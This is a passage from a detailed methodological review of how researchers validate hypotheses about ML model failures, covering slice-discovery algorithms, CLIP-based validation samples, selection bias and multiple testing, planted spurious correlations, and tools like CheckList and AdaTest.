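The researchers first turned each hypothesis into a search phrase, usually starting with something like "a photo of a giraffe and". CLIP then scored every giraffe photo by how close its embedding was to the phrase's. The researchers looked through the 80 highest-scoring photos and kept the first 40 that matched the hypothesis, or all the matches if there were fewer. They needed at least 15 matches to test a hypothesis.

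The researchers wrote a labelling guide with criteria for each hypothesis and made sure that the criteria agreed with the photos the student had marked as matching. For the feeding hypothesis, a photo had to include at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth. By these criteria, a photo of a giraffe chewing leaves behind a tourist counts, although nobody is feeding it. Another team might define feeding differently and get a different accuracy, but the guide is public, so readers can see which criteria were used.

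While labelling, the researchers didn't know which algorithm a hypothesis came from or how often the model was wrong on the selected photos. This matters most for borderline cases. Someone who hoped Domino would perform best, and knew the model had missed the giraffe in a photo, might be more willing to count that photo as a match for a Domino hypothesis.

A sample of 15 photos is also small enough for a wrong hypothesis to pass by chance. If the model finds 80% of all giraffes and 70% of those in feeding photos, the true gap is 10 points, so the hypothesis is wrong at the 20-point threshold. It would pass about 13% of the time with a random sample of 15 feeding photos, and about 6% of the time with 40.

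### Easy photos and three ways to measure the gap

The bigger problem is that CLIP doesn't pick photos at random. To see how much this matters, Johnson and colleagues took the 100 photos of each object that scored highest for a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They compared the model's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on all photos of the object:

| Object | Top 100 photos in the search | All photos |
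|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% |
| Train | 81% | 73% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% |

Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP gives high scores to typical, unobstructed views of an object, which are also easier for the model. For example, a whole head of broccoli on a plate is easier to recognise than a few green pieces in a stew. Skis were the only exception.

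The photos that match a hypothesis come from the same kind of search, so they are probably too easy as well. In their main analysis, the researchers tried to cancel this out by comparing the matching photos with the top 100 photos instead of the whole class. Suppose the model finds the broccoli in 60% of the retrieved photos of broccoli soup. It finds the broccoli in 88% of the top 100 photos, so the gap is 28 points and the hypothesis counts as correct. If the comparison were with all broccoli photos, where the model finds the broccoli in 58%, the gap would be −2 points and the hypothesis would count as wrong.

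This correction assumes that the search favours easy photos equally in both samples, which is doubtful for rare groups. If the dataset has only 30 photos of broccoli soup and the search finds nearly all of them, the 60% is close to the model's true accuracy on soup. The model then does no worse on soup than on broccoli in general, but the main method still reports a gap of 28 points.

The researchers also tried two other methods. The first kept the same matching photos but compared them with the whole class, as the formula for the performance gap requires. The second also changed the search. All the photos in a giraffe search already show giraffes, so the word "giraffe" doesn't narrow the search. A photo could score highly for "a photo of a giraffe and zebra" by looking very much like a giraffe, with no zebra in it. The researchers therefore ranked photos by how much better they fitted a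 phrase with the zebra than one without it, a method they call contrastive retrieval.

They compared the two searches on five hypotheses, one per object, looking at 80 photos from each search. On average, 75% of the photos from the contrastive search matched the hypothesis, compared with 48% from the standard search. But the matching photos from the contrastive search were also harder, with the model's accuracy at 30% on them and 47% on those from the standard search. The model and the hypotheses were the same, so the choice of search alone changed the accuracy by 17 points, almost as much as the 20-point threshold.

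With the threshold fixed at 20 points, the three methods gave these shares of correct hypotheses:

| Search and comparison | All hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search, top 100 photos | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard search, whole class | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Contrastive search, whole class | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first and random errors last in all three results, and the difference between those two was always significant. PlaneSpot never beat random errors significantly, and Domino beat PlaneSpot significantly only with the contrastive search (p = 0.03). The consistent order makes the ranking more trustworthy, but the three results are far from independent because they largely concern the same hypotheses, and the first two rows use the same matching photos.

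The overall share of correct hypotheses is much less certain. It is 37% by one method and 68% by another. The 37% is probably too low, because it mostly compares easy photos with an ordinary class. The 68% is probably too high, because the contrastive search seems to pick photos that are harder than the group as a whole. The 68% also covers 160 hypotheses instead of 136, because the search found enough photos for more of them. The true share is probably in between, but nothing in the study shows that 51% is the best estimate. Sorting every photo of one object for a few hypotheses would have shown which method comes closest, but the paper reports no such check.

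### Queries and rewriting in Errudite

Johnson and colleagues cite only three earlier studies that checked whether users' hypotheses were correct. One of them, Gao and colleagues' study of adaptive testing, also used CLIP to search for matching images, while the other two took different approaches.

With text, software can often find every example in a group, so nobody needs to draw a sample. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that lets the user define a group with a precise query, such as "questions longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long questions", and returns every example that fits, including those the model got right. Wu and colleagues also reviewed ten papers in which researchers had sorted errors by hand, and found that each covered between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

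The main example is BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by selecting a piece of text from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF selects John Debney, although the paragraph says that Debney arranged the theme in 1996 and Murray Gold arranged it in 2005. This suggests that BiDAF correctly looks for a person's name, but that other names in the paragraph can lead it to select the wrong one. Four of the ten experts in the user study came up with a version of this hypothesis on their own.

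A query for such errors finds 192, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors. This seems to support the idea, but distractors make little difference to the model's accuracy. It gives exactly the right answer to 80% of questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a date, and to 79% of those where the paragraph contains other entities of the same type. Wu and colleagues also point out that the model is right 88% of the time when it picks an entity of the correct type. This figure is less useful because every right answer has the correct type, so the restriction removes only wrong answers and was bound to raise the accuracy.

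A distractor could still cause a particular error. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with "#" and ran the model again. It gave the right answer in 91 cases, chose a different wrong answer in 56, and selected the same place in the text, including the "#", in 45. Distractors seem to explain a good part of these errors, even though the model usually copes with them. However, the experiment has no comparison group. Replacing any wrong answer gives the model a second try, and some second tries will succeed whether or not the first answer was a distractor.

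The ten experts (four graduate students and six people from industry) had all developed models for this kind of task. In 90-minute sessions, they first tried to reproduce an error analysis by BiDAF's developers, who had sorted 50 errors by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning that the model selects slightly too much or too little text. The experts rated their confidence that their queries captured this category at 4.8 out of 5 on average, yet the share of all errors that their queries selected ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%. One expert allowed the answer to be off by up to two tokens on each side, while another required a high overlap with the right answer. A query makes a check repeatable, as does a labelling guide like Johnson and colleagues', but two people can still write different queries or guides for the same description.

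The experts then explored the model freely. All of them reported at least one finding, and those who had believed the distractor idea rejected or revised it after seeing how often the model was right. This is good evidence that seeing a model's successes can correct a false belief. It is weaker evidence of how many of the experts' other findings were true, because the experts judged these themselves and nobody did the same task without the tool for comparison.

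### Failure reports from the crowd

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, started from other people's explanations. They trained a model to detect whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses, and it was right on more than 99% of photos. They then showed crowd workers photos it had misclassified and asked why it might have failed. The 163 resulting reports mentioned things like thin frames or rimless, reflective glasses. A tool called Deblinder displays common phrases from the reports on a map, with similar phrases close together, and developers can group related reports into a hypothesis.

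Users can notice problems that developers overlook, and *WeAudit* (2025) extends this work to generative AI. But Cabrera and colleagues explain why even many reports can't confirm a hypothesis. The reports cover only errors, so the model may still recognise most clear glasses correctly. The workers' explanations may also be wrong. For example, the people with clear glasses may all have worn them low on the nose, and that position may have confused the model.

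Deblinder has one check for each problem. For the first, the developer finds new photos of people with clear glasses, for example on Flickr, and measures how often the model is right. For the second, the developer edits a photo, perhaps by darkening the frames, and sees whether the prediction changes. The edit tests the cause better because everything else in the photo stays the same, provided the edit doesn't leave traces that affect the model.

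In the Flickr check, the developer should compare the model's accuracy on clear glasses with its accuracy on ordinary glasses, using Flickr photos for both. The model's 99% accuracy isn't a fair baseline because it comes from celebrity portraits, including many without glasses. If the model finds only 70% of clear glasses on Flickr, it may do worse on Flickr photos or on glasses in general, rather than on clear glasses specifically.

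Ten people with at least three years of machine learning experience, eight PhD candidates and two software developers, tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. After a ten-minute introduction, each created two or three hypotheses and tried one of the checks on images that the researchers supplied. Cabrera and colleagues report that the participants found consistent failures with evidence to support them. The study shows that people can carry out these checks in a short session, but it had no comparison group. Because the researchers supplied the images, it also doesn't show whether developers would gather a fair sample on their own.

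### Planting the flaw

Researchers can avoid the search for matching examples by building a flaw into the model themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to test explanation methods, which are meant to show what a model bases its predictions on. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. The model learned to associate the tag with that age group. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

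They then confirmed that the model relied on the tag. They took X-rays that the model had assigned to other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many the model switched to the pre-puberty group. They called the model spurious if more than 85% switched. In a normal model, fewer than 10% could switch, for all three signals and every class. This check is cleaner than a photo search because it compares the same image with and without the tag.

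For the user study, 200 people assessed models that identify dog breeds. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most for a prediction.
- TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that somebody has chosen in advance, such as floppy ears.
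- Influence functions list the training images that affected a prediction most.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
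| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the spurious model with any of the methods. With a warning, they rejected it only when they saw TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't work when the user doesn't already know what to look for. This is slightly too strong, because even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. Influence functions didn't help people tell the models apart.

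TCAV's success is also of limited use, because it can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to test for hospital tags, and thinking of that is the hardest part of finding the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Specialists might have done better. The ratings also don't show whether people found the planted flaw, since someone could reject the model for the wrong reason. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. But it relies on a metric for comparing explanation methods, which can't show whether people would notice what the explanations contain.

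### Natural or planted errors?

Researchers who plant errors can count how many of them people miss. Nobody knows how many weaknesses Johnson and colleagues' COCO model had, so the researchers could estimate what share of the students' hypotheses were correct, but not what share of its weaknesses the students had found. A tool that led everyone to the same obvious weakness could score 100% on their measure and still leave dangerous failures undiscovered.

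The known answer covers only the planted flaw, though. A model with a planted hospital tag may also have natural weaknesses, such as poor accuracy on blurry X-rays. If researchers count only the tag as correct, a participant who discovers the weakness on blurry X-rays gets no credit for a true finding.

Planted errors can also be unrealistically easy to find. Plumb and colleagues' models failed almost completely on the affected groups, and Adebayo and colleagues used only models in which the planted signal changed more than 85% of predictions. The size of a flaw can affect how well a tool works. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies on using explanations and human feedback to fix text models, mostly classifiers. They note that one tool, FIND, worked better on major flaws, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language,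 than on less obvious ones, such as those in a model trained on reviews of one type of product and used on another.

Success with planted errors is weak evidence that people can find natural ones. Failure is more informative, because people who miss a flaw that controls most predictions will probably miss subtler ones too. But some planted flaws are hard to find because they are artificial. People can guess that snow causes trouble for a camera, but they have no reason to suspect that one breed of dog always appears in front of a blurred background.

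Some studies use natural flaws that researchers already know about. Five of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used 20Newsgroups, a collection of texts sorted by topic. Some writers' punctuation habits reveal the topic, so a model can learn to rely on punctuation instead of content. Researchers can check whether participants find this flaw without having to plant it. But a well-known flaw may be easier to find than one that nobody has noticed yet, and experienced participants may have read about it before the study.

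## Why can a coherent slice lead to a wrong hypothesis?

Someone who sees 20 photos of giraffes with zebras, most of them marked as errors, will probably conclude that the model has trouble with zebras. This conclusion looks more convincing when more of the photos fit the description. Johnson and colleagues checked whether it is also more likely to be true. They compared the number of displayed photos that matched each student hypothesis about a Domino or PlaneSpot slice with the result of the validation sample.

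The number of photos that matched a hypothesis was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (both always rise together), was 0.06 (p = 0.60). The correlation between the number of matching photos and the size of the performance gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the algorithms' slices.

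Earlier papers treated coherent slices as a sign of success. For example, d'Eon and colleagues argued that Spotlight was better than a competing method because the other method's slices appeared to "share little in common".

### How much the correlation can tell us

Johnson and colleagues conclude that coherence does not imply correctness. The data support this, because four in ten of the best-fitting hypotheses were wrong. But they also predicted that the number of matching photos would be unrelated to correctness, and they count their result as support for this prediction. That is a much stronger claim, and a study of this size can't establish it.

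With about 85 hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.06 runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.27. Suppose the true correlation were 0.27 and the chance of being right rose steadily with the number of matching photos. The better-fitting half of the hypotheses would then be correct about 72% of the time and the other half about 50%. That difference would matter to a developer who can test only a few hypotheses. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval assumes that the hypotheses are independent, but 15 students wrote them and up to three describe the same slice.

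The correlation stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 when the researchers estimated the gap in two other ways. This makes it less likely that they missed a strong link because of the photo search, but it doesn't narrow the interval much.

The number of matching photos is also an imperfect measure of coherence, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on how broad the description is, and students were told to cover as many photos as possible. "Giraffes outdoors" might match all 20 photos in a slice, but it also matches nearly every giraffe in the dataset, so its gap must be close to zero. "Giraffes behind a fence" might match only 11 and describe a real weakness. Broad descriptions like the first lower the correlation, which could partly hide any tendency for coherent slices to contain real weaknesses.

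### How an algorithm can make a normal group look bad

Johnson and colleagues' main explanation is selection. They suspect that misleading slices result naturally from designing algorithms to return errors.

Here is an invented example. A dataset contains 200 photos of giraffes with zebras, and the model finds the giraffe in 160 of them. Its accuracy on this group is 80%, the same as on all giraffe photos, so zebras make no difference. An algorithm returns a slice of 20 of these photos, 14 of which are errors:

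| Photos of giraffes with zebras | Number | Giraffe found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Not in the slice | 180 | 154 | 86% |
| Whole group | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Every photo in the slice fits the description "giraffes with zebras", so the slice is coherent. The user sees an accuracy of 30% next to a class average of 80% and concludes that the model is 50 points less accurate when zebras are present, although its true accuracy is the same with and without them.

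Plumb and colleagues described an extreme version of this problem in 2022. If a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, an algorithm could return only the 10% that the model gets wrong, and the user might believe that the model always fails on photos of zebras with people.

Domino and PlaneSpot both use the model's predictions or confidence to form clusters, so two nearly identical photos can end up in different clusters if the model got one right and the other wrong.

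An excess of night scenes in a random sample of errors can point to a real weakness. In an algorithm's slice, the same excess is much weaker evidence, because the algorithm groups photos by similarity. Almost any such group will have some unusually frequent feature, whether or not it is related to the errors.

Ignoring the model's mistakes when forming the groups would address this problem but make the algorithms worse at finding real weaknesses. When Plumb and colleagues tuned PlaneSpot on simple generated images, it found 57% of the planted groups if it ignored the model's confidence and 95% with the best setting they tried. Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that future tools should return a more representative sample of each group. In the zebra example, such a tool would show the user 20 photos, and the model would be right about roughly 16 of them, so the group would no longer look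 like a weakness.

Benchmarks with planted errors can easily miss this problem. Plumb and colleagues also counted how many of the slices returned on their generated images did not belong to any planted group. The share was only 2% for PlaneSpot and 7% for Domino, far below the shares of wrong hypotheses in the user study. The two figures measure different things, but we should also expect few false slices on the generated images because these models made almost no errors outside the planted groups. The algorithms therefore had few errors to combine into a misleading slice. An ordinary model that misses a fifth of all giraffes gives them many more.

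Other benchmarks don't count false slices. Konforti and colleagues compare methods by finding, for each known error group, the returned slice whose top ten images contain the most members of that group. A method that also returned several coherent slices on which the model does fine would get the same score.

### The worst of many groups

Even an algorithm that ignored errors when forming groups could mislead people if it then showed them only the groups with the lowest accuracy. Suppose it sorts giraffe photos into 100 groups of 20 by appearance alone, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on every group. By chance, the model will score 60% or less on about three of the groups. If the user sees only those three, each looks like a weakness of at least 20 points.

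Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how this can happen with a language model. In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 56 of 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They then looked for properties of the questions, such as text length, that were associated with errors. They used some of the questions to find patterns and the rest, the holdout set, to check them.

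In one analysis, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference in error rates of at least 10 points on the first part of the data. When the researchers compared these differences with ones they got after randomly shuffling which questions had which property, only one of the 20 stood out. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions about texts with a high density of names and similar phrases. On the holdout set, that difference was 5 points.

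The 36-point difference has a p-value of 0.008 when tested alone. But if none of the 34 properties mattered and they were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low about a quarter of the time. The standard correction for testing many properties raises the p-value to 0.28.

Real patterns can shrink too, but they usually don't disappear. Repantis and colleagues also wrote 160 questions that required the model to find a project's code in linked tables. Some questions needed three lookups and others needed one. The error rate was 67 percentage points higher for the three-lookup questions in the first half of the set and still 48 points higher in the second half.

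The researchers also ran SliceLine, an algorithm that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates. On LongBench v2, where the model's overall error rate was 51%, SliceLine found a group of questions with an error rate of 93%. These questions had a shorter text, a large overlap between question and text, and a low density of names. The group is coherent because these three properties define it. It includes every question in the sample that has all three, so successes can't be missing as they were in the zebra example. But SliceLine considers many combinations, so the worst one can still have a high error rate by chance. Repantis and colleagues treat such groups as candidates to check.

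With more data, fewer groups would have low accuracy by chance, but an algorithm could still build a misleading slice by selecting errors. If each of the 100 giraffe groups had 200 photos instead of 20, almost none would fall to 60% accuracy by chance. But at the same accuracy, a dataset with 2,000 photos of giraffes with zebras would contain 400 errors, making it even easier for an algorithm to fill a slice of 20 with only errors.

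### Why a fresh sample helps

A validation sample deals with both problems if the person gathering it chooses examples using only the description, without knowing whether the model was right. The successes that the algorithm left out then appear in their normal proportion. In the zebra example, the model would find the giraffe in about 32 of 40 random photos of giraffes with zebras, so the measured gap would be around zero. New photos also correct for luck, since a group that scored 60% by chance has an expected accuracy of 80% on them.

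However, the sample has to exclude the photos in the slice. Johnson and colleagues describe their validation photos as new, but they searched the same test photos that the algorithms had sorted into slices, and they don't mention removing those in the slice. Suppose a search for giraffes with zebras returned all 20 photos from the slice plus 20 typical ones from the rest of the group. The model's accuracy on these 40 would be about 58%, and the hypothesis would pass the 20-point threshold even though zebras make no difference.

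Some of the hypotheses that counted as correct may therefore be wrong. Domino could have benefited most, because both it and the search relied on CLIP, so the search was more likely to return photos from the slice. The lists of matching photos are public, so somebody could count how many also appeared in the slices. Removing the slice and testing on the remaining photos doesn't solve this either, because it makes the model look too good. In the table above, the model's accuracy on the remaining 180 photos is 86%.

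Other researchers have built similar checks into their tools. *SubROC* (2025) searches for weak subgroups in one part of the data and tests them on another. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random sets of the same size and mix of classes, and corrects for the number of subgroups tested. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each example fits a hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more likely as the fit improves. This can help when a group has no clear boundary, but the vision-language model that judges the fit can make mistakes.

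A weakness can be real and still fail such a check. In simulations with the sample sizes from the LongBench v2 audit, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. The difference had to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of the simulations.

### Why people describe the same slice differently

Selection and chance can mislead everyone in the same way, but people also disagree about what a slice shows. Three students described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices. Two of the three were equivalent for another 45%, and all three differed for the remaining 30%.

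All three students described the photos in one PlaneSpot slice as "broccoli on pizza". Their agreement shows that the pattern is easy to spot, but it is weak evidence that the model has trouble detecting broccoli on pizza. The students all saw the same 20 photos, so if the algorithm had left out the pizzas on which the model found the broccoli, none of them could have noticed.

The level of agreement depends on what counts as equivalent. Johnson and colleagues had two annotators compare the descriptions in pairs and counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator thought so. This gave 48 equivalent pairs out of 120, but the annotators disagreed about 22 of them. If both had needed to agree, only 26 pairs would have counted, and all three students could have agreed on at most eight of the 40 slices (20%).

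However, the annotators had to treat two descriptions as different if even a few photos might fit only one of them. The instructions gave "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as an example. Some of the disagreements may therefore be too small to matter to a developer.

Larger disagreements are possible because every photo has many features, and photos that share one often share others. In 2019, Hohman and colleagues found that a model recognised tench, a type of fish, partly by the hands holding them. This suggests that the model does worse on "tench without people holding them". Plumb and colleagues looked at the photos again and thought this description was too broad and the real problem was tench underwater. They tested this with photos from Google Images, and the model recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater.

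The result for nets is good evidence that the model can classify photos correctly without hands in them. The evidence that water causes the failures is weaker, because the difference between nets and water is only four photos, which could easily be chance, and even an accuracy of 88% would not count as a failure at a 20-point threshold.

A slice can also suggest a description that is too narrow. Plumb and colleagues cite an example from the Domino paper in which the model was made to fail on people wearing glasses, but the slice showed men wearing glasses. A user could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against men. A validation sample of men with glasses would not correct this, because the model does fail on them. The user would also have to test women with glasses and men without them.

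A slice's description can fit a group on which the model really does perform poorly, but suggest the wrong cause. On COCO, Plumb and colleagues found that a model was less confident about cups in photos without dining tables, including photos of sports stadiums. The model may rely on the table to recognise the cup. But cups in stadium photos are also tiny, and shrinking the photo for input to the model may leave only a few pixels of cup. "Cups in stadiums" and "very small cups" could describe the same slice, and both descriptions could pass a test against a validation sample even if only size matters. To separate them, a developer would need photos in which the two features don't occur together, such as close-ups of cups in a stadium and distant cups on a dining table.

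Johnson and colleagues argue that disagreement can be useful for this reason. A team could collect and discuss several descriptions of a slice instead of relying on one person's. They also suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a hypothesis, which may reduce confirmation bias. Both ideas seem sensible, but the study didn't test them. Testing more descriptions also raises the chance of accepting one by luck, so a team that tries ten per slice needs larger validation samples.

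### What coherence is still good for

Coherence is still useful. Yu and colleagues want slices to be coherent "for convenience of interpretation", and this is the right reason. A doctor can understand "patients without chest drains", the group that Eyuboglu and colleagues describe. A description like this can be wrong, but a hospital can check it by collecting X-rays of such patients and measuring the model's accuracy on them. The hospital couldn't collect that validation sample if nobody could describe the slice.

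But slices that look incoherent can contain real weaknesses, so developers shouldn't simply discard them. Plumb and colleagues examined the planted groups that PlaneSpot had missed and found that, on average, 57% of the images in these groups were in slices that mixed several planted groups. They then looked at ten of the worst cases in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map of the images. In eight, the groups were easy to tell apart by eye, so a person could have separated weaknesses that the algorithm had merged.

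## Do people find more failures when a tool suggests tests?

A slice comes from a fixed dataset, so it can only reveal failures on examples already collected. Testers can also make up new inputs. If a model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, testers could type "I didn't love the food" and check that the model labels it negative. But it is hard to think of inputs that the model gets wrong.

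Three user studies from 2020 to 2022 tested whether a tool's suggestions help people find model failures. People found roughly two to ten times as many failures with the suggestions as without them. However, a failure in these studies is usually a single input that the model got wrong. The studies did not count how often people correctly described a whole group of inputs, which Johnson and colleagues measured for slices.

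### A list of things to test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering. Testers work through a list of capabilities that most language tasks require, such as coping with typos, negation or the order of events, and test each one. CheckList also includes templates, which are sentences with gaps. A tester can turn "I didn't love the food" into a template with gaps for the negation, the verb and the noun. A language model suggests words for the gaps, and the software fills them in to produce hundreds of sentences.

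The user study had 18 participants, eight from industry and ten from academia, with at least a graduate course in language processing or equivalent experience. They had two hours, including instructions, to test BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers had trained it to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Six participants got no help, six got the list of capabilities with short descriptions, and six got the list and the templates. These are the averages per participant:

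| | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Here, a bug is a test whose failures the participant rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale, where 3 means "worth investigating and fixing" and 5 means that no model with this bug should be in production.

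People with the list and the templates found almost three times as many bugs as people without help. Most of this gain came with the list alone, which is just a page of advice. The templates added 0.7 bugs on average, which is less than the spread within either group, so with six people per group this difference could easily be due to chance.

The list led people to write more tests, and a larger share of those tests revealed a bug, about 54% compared with 38% in the group without help. The people without help mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos, and seem to have found few bugs because they didn't think of anything else to try.

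Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, and someone who has just spent two hours hunting for bugs may exaggerate how severe they are. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked a person who hadn't written any tests to rate the bugs again. The overall results were nearly identical, which is reassuring, though only one person did the second rating.

The templates also help testers estimate how often a model fails, which the number of bugs doesn't capture. A model that gets 20% of negated sentences wrong will still get all five sentences right in a five-sentence test about a third of the time. With 198 sentences, the tester gets a fairly precise failure rate for that type of sentence.

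Ribeiro and colleagues also held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model, which predicts whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The team came up with about 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This shows that a well-tested product can still have undiscovered bugs, but the team might have found many of them in five hours of testing without CheckList.

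### How the adaptive loop works

CheckList uses the same list whatever the model gets wrong. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presented AdaTest, whose suggestions depend on earlier results.

The tester starts with a topic, such as negated opinions, and a few example tests. Each test consists of a sentence and an expectation, such as that the model should not call the sentence positive. AdaTest puts several of these tests (seven by default) into a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which writes similar ones. AdaTest then runs the new sentences through the tested model and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The tester looks at the top few, discards those that make no sense or don't belong to the topic, and accepts the rest. The accepted tests can become examples in the next prompt. AdaTest favours those with the worst failures and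 puts them near the end of the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 the most.

One participant in the AdaTest study accepted the following suggestions one after another while testing Microsoft's sentiment model:

| Accepted suggestion | Model's confidence that it is positive | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 | Passed |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 | Passed |
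| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.60 | Failed |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 | Failed |

All four sentences are negative. The model gets the first one right. The second isn't a failure either, because with three possible labels, "positive" can't rank first with a confidence of 0.28. But it is closer to a failure, so it is a better example for GPT-3 than the first. The model gets the third wrong, and it gets the fourth wrong with high confidence. The tester reached this last error by accepting suggestions, without having to guess that a complaint about eggs would fool the model.

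However, the sequence doesn't show why the model fails. The last two sentences differ in the dish and in the word "very", and either difference could have raised the model's confidence. To find out which did, the tester could try "I didn't think the Thai escargot was very good".

The loop also needs a person to reject false failures. In a topic about identity, the tests were sentences that the model should not label negative, such as "I am a racial minority". GPT-3 then suggested "I am tired of being silenced". The model correctly labeled this negative, but AdaTest scored it as a failure. If nobody had rejected the sentence, it could have led GPT-3 to write more complaints that the model correctly labels negative.

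The loop could also find one kind of failure and keep producing variations of it. AdaTest therefore adds random noise to the scores when it chooses examples for the prompt, skips some tests at random, and penalises tests that resemble those it has already chosen.

AdaVision, the tool with which Gao and colleagues found the missed stop signs in snow, applies the same idea to photographs. It doesn't generate images but searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. The first search uses only the name of the topic. Later searches also use up to three of the photos that the tester has marked as passed or failed. AdaVision draws these at random, giving photo $j$ a weight of

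$$\alpha_j = 1 - y_j\,s_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and $s_j$ is the model's confidence in its answer. With a confidence of 0.9, a failure has a weight of 1.9 and a pass has a weight of 0.1, so AdaVision is 19 times as likely to draw the failure. It then searches for images that lie between the chosen photos and the topic name in CLIP's embedding space. After a tester has marked a few snowy stop signs as failures, the next search can return more of them even if nobody has typed "snow".

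### Five times and ten times as many failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg first tested AdaTest with ten experts with a background in machine learning and language processing. The experts looked for failures in the sentiment model and in GPT-2, a 2019 language model that suggested the next words of a sentence. Each expert completed eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList. They started every task with four tests that the model passed, then tried to find as many failures within the topic as possible.

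The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The 80 sessions gave 40 comparisons between the tools, and AdaTest did worse in only one, by a single failure. The researchers randomized the order of the tools and built a web interface for CheckList that resembled AdaTest's and showed results immediately. Practice or a clumsy CheckList interface is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

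But we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the adaptive loop. With AdaTest, GPT-3 wrote whole sentences, while CheckList only suggested words for the gaps in a template. Experts might have found many more failures than with CheckList even if GPT-3 had written hundreds of sentences on the topic without ever learning which ones failed. A third group with such a tool would have shown how much the adaptation adds.

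The second study had 24 participants from the United States with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a comment is, by looking for harmless political statements that it rated as toxic. They tested one topic with progressive opinions and one with conservative opinions, and were supposed to write only statements they would feel comfortable posting online. For the opinions they didn't share, they had to imagine being someone from the other side.

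The baseline was an improved version of Dynabench, a website where people try to fool models. There, participants wrote their own statements and saw the model's rating change with every keystroke. With AdaTest, they found about ten times as many failures per minute. Microsoft, where both researchers worked, described the result more cautiously as "up to a tenfold improvement".

This comparison is less fair than the one with the experts. For each topic, participants always used the baseline for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, so they could apply what they had learned about the model when they used AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which is how much participants improved with the baseline between their first and second topics. By then, they had spent 15 minutes testing with the two tools, so 2.5 probably overstates what they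 could learn in the first five minutes. Even after dividing by 2.5, AdaTest would be about four times as effective.

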